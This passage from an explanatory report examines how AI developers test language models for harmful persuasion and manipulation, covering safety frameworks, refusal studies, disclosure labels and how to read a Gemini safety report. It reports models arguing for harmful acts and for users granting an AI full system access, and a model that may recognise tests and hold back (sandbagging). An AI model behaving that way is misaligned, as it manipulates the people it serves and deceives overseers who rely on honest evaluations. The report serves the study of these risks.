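The third question remains open because neither the study nor the framework specifies what result would trigger an alert. The model affected both beliefs and spending in the investment task, and the threshold requires changes in both. The company decides whether those changes were "substantial" or could lead to severe harm.

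Google released some of these results in November 2025, in the model card and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The counts of manipulative tactics and the detailed results by subject and country did not appear until March 2026. Google DeepMind says these evaluations are the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation, so the March 2026 study is worth reading alongside any newer Gemini report.

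### What other developers publish

OpenAI used to rate each major model for persuasion before release. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium, the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a release. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi objects that this one label covered findings that differed between modalities, such as text and voice. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which modality led to the rating.

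In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to limit its thresholds to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It removed persuasion, which it now handles through usage rules and monitoring after release. A bank transfer that a pensioner is persuaded to make can be both instant and irreversible, although a slow drift in public opinion fits the criteria badly. In Fortune's report on the change, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called removing persuasion a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said persuasion could be especially dangerous for some people, such as children.

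As a result, OpenAI's framework no longer commits it to hold back a model for being too persuasive. OpenAI can use its rules on use to stop a campaign it notices, but nobody can learn from those rules beforehand what a model could do. Outside researchers have filled part of this gap by including OpenAI's models in their own experiments, but they usually test a model only after its release and can't delay it.

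Akbulut and colleagues list Anthropic and Meta among the developers that have mentioned manipulation or related ideas in public documents. Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024, and its experiment with 50 analysts measured influence on real professionals. Both are research results, not statements that a particular model is below a threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities to assess, along with cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

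Akbulut and colleagues say the standards for such tests are still at an early stage. Until developers use a common standard, a reader can't rank two companies' models by comparing the companies' verdicts on them.

### Will the model agree to persuade?

A developer may instead point out that its model refuses harmful requests. This claim is about propensity and needs a different test. Kowal, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built one in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). They instructed each model to persuade a second model, playing the user, on 600 topics. A third model judged whether each message attempted to persuade.

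The topics fell into six categories:

- **Harmless facts**, such as that light travels faster than sound.
- **Harmless opinions**, such as that cake is better than pie.
- **Controversial views**, such as that vaccines should be a personal choice.
- **Conspiracy theories**, such as that corporations are behind Ebola outbreaks.
- **Undermining control**, such as that the user should give the AI full access to a computer system.
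- **Clearly harmful acts**, such as kidnapping people for ransom.

Because no real person heard the harmful arguments, the test could cover topics that no ethics committee would allow in a persuasion experiment, but it can't show whether anyone would have been convinced. It also doesn't show how often a model would raise such topics by itself, because it measures compliance with an instruction.

All the models argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for harmful ones. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most extreme topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, depending on the subcategory. After Kowal and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on harmful examples, it almost never refused.

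A model's refusal rate is weak evidence about its successor's, because the rate can change quickly between versions. After Kowal and colleagues told Google about their results, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for extreme positions less often, by over 50 percentage points. But a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse.

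The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues used the same kind of judge on conversations with real people. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, the same share as the version without safeguards. GPT-5.2 refused almost every such request but could still debunk the theories, so strong refusals need not make a model useless for correcting false beliefs.

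However, a refusal protects people only from that model. Google DeepMind itself warns that publishing a model's weights, as developers of open-weight models do, may allow people to remove any safeguards. Suppose the best closed model could raise belief in a false claim by 20 points but always refuses, while an open model could raise it by 12 and has no safeguards left. A propagandist will use the open model, so the closed model's refusals prevent 8 points of persuasion rather than 20, and that number shrinks as open models improve.

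Refusals also work best when the request looks harmful. A model may refuse to help recruit terrorists but agree to write a friendly delivery reminder, which is all the text a fraudster needs for a scam.

### Labels and warnings

Some safeguards act on the listener instead. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested that idea in the last week of July with 1,500 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with the same chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for a policy. The researchers randomly varied only what participants saw around the conversation.

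| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people knew they had talked to an AI even without it. Revealing the aim and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), even though everyone had already read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

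No group had a neutral chat, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the shift within each group. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method, and its orders to hide that aim, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Participants also had to complete at least two rounds of messages. In ordinary life, some people might close the window as soon as they read such a notice, which would make disclosure more protective than the experiment suggests.

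A general warning may help when nobody discloses the aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some participants first read the short warning described earlier. In the second experiment, others also learned which side the model would take.

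Overall, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In points, the reduction was 2.1 (0.7 to 3.4), about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two figures probably differ because the change without a warning varied greatly between issues, and the two calculations weight the issues differently. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of the percentage result, but not of the reduction in points.

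Telling people which side the model would take had no clear extra benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but the experiments did not test how it affects people's responses to a chatbot giving good advice.

A developer can count a warning as a safeguard only where the developer controls what users see. It can add a warning to its own app, but a campaign that builds a chatbot on the developer's model designs its own screen and can leave the warning out. The EU could require that campaign to disclose its chatbot's instructions, and an auditor could check that the disclosure was true, but a scammer would ignore the requirement. People might also stop noticing a warning they see every day, and both studies tested the warning only around a single conversation.

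### Reading the Gemini 4 Argon report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, the report is 217 pages long, and many readers will see only the summary. In the summary, the company says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It names three such thresholds, which concern cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight.

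"Unmitigated" means that the statement concerns inherent risk, before safeguards. "Approaching" means that the model may be close to a threshold, and "cannot rule out" means that the company lacks the evidence to exclude this. So the sentence does not mean that Argon has reached any of the three thresholds. The list omits manipulation, which suggests that Google DeepMind considers Argon further from that threshold, but the summary doesn't state this. The conclusions of the report's 15-page section on manipulation contain the finding to quote.

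The report's chapter on misuse safeguards has separate tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and similar weapons, but none for manipulation. This is consistent with the framework, which requires no special safeguards for a model below a threshold. But a reassuring conclusion about manipulation would then depend on the capability test alone. If that test underestimated the model, the chapter would offer no evidence that anything else would limit the harm.

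Before relying on the conclusion, a reader should look for five things in the section on manipulation.

1. **The failing result.** "Below the alert threshold" means little without the threshold's value and the model's score.
2. **The comparison.** If Google DeepMind again used one-sided cards, the result shows how much the model adds to other persuasion, not its total effect. An improvement or decline since an earlier model also depends on which model that is. Thezvi complains that the report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, in ways that always favour Argon.
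3. **The people and subjects.** The earlier study found that results from one country or subject often did not carry over to another.
4. **How hard the model tried.** Thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. A model that recognises a manipulation test might hold back. The report discusses deliberate underperformance under its own heading for chemical and biological risks but not for manipulation, so a reader should check the part on elicitation, which covers how the testers drew out the model's abilities.
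5. **Who else tested it.** The section includes independent external testing. Its value depends on whether the outsiders ran experiments with people or only reviewed the company's results, and on whether they could publish a disagreement.

thezvi found many of the report's scores impossible to interpret and worries about the industry's move towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgment. Such judgments work, he argues, only if the company has a strong safety culture. They do have one advantage over a fixed cut-off, because experts can respond to a danger that no single score captures. Publishing the cut-off as well would let outsiders see when the experts had overruled it.

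The ministry needs to know whether its analysts will accept the model's choice of method without considering another. Even a well-supported verdict on Argon might not settle this, because a test modelled on the March study would show whether a model with a hidden goal can sway members of the public in a short conversation. Analysts could accept a method too readily from a model that has no hidden goal and scores poorly as a persuader. The ministry could ask Google DeepMind for an experiment like Anthropic's, with experienced health analysts and an agent that isn't told to favour one option.
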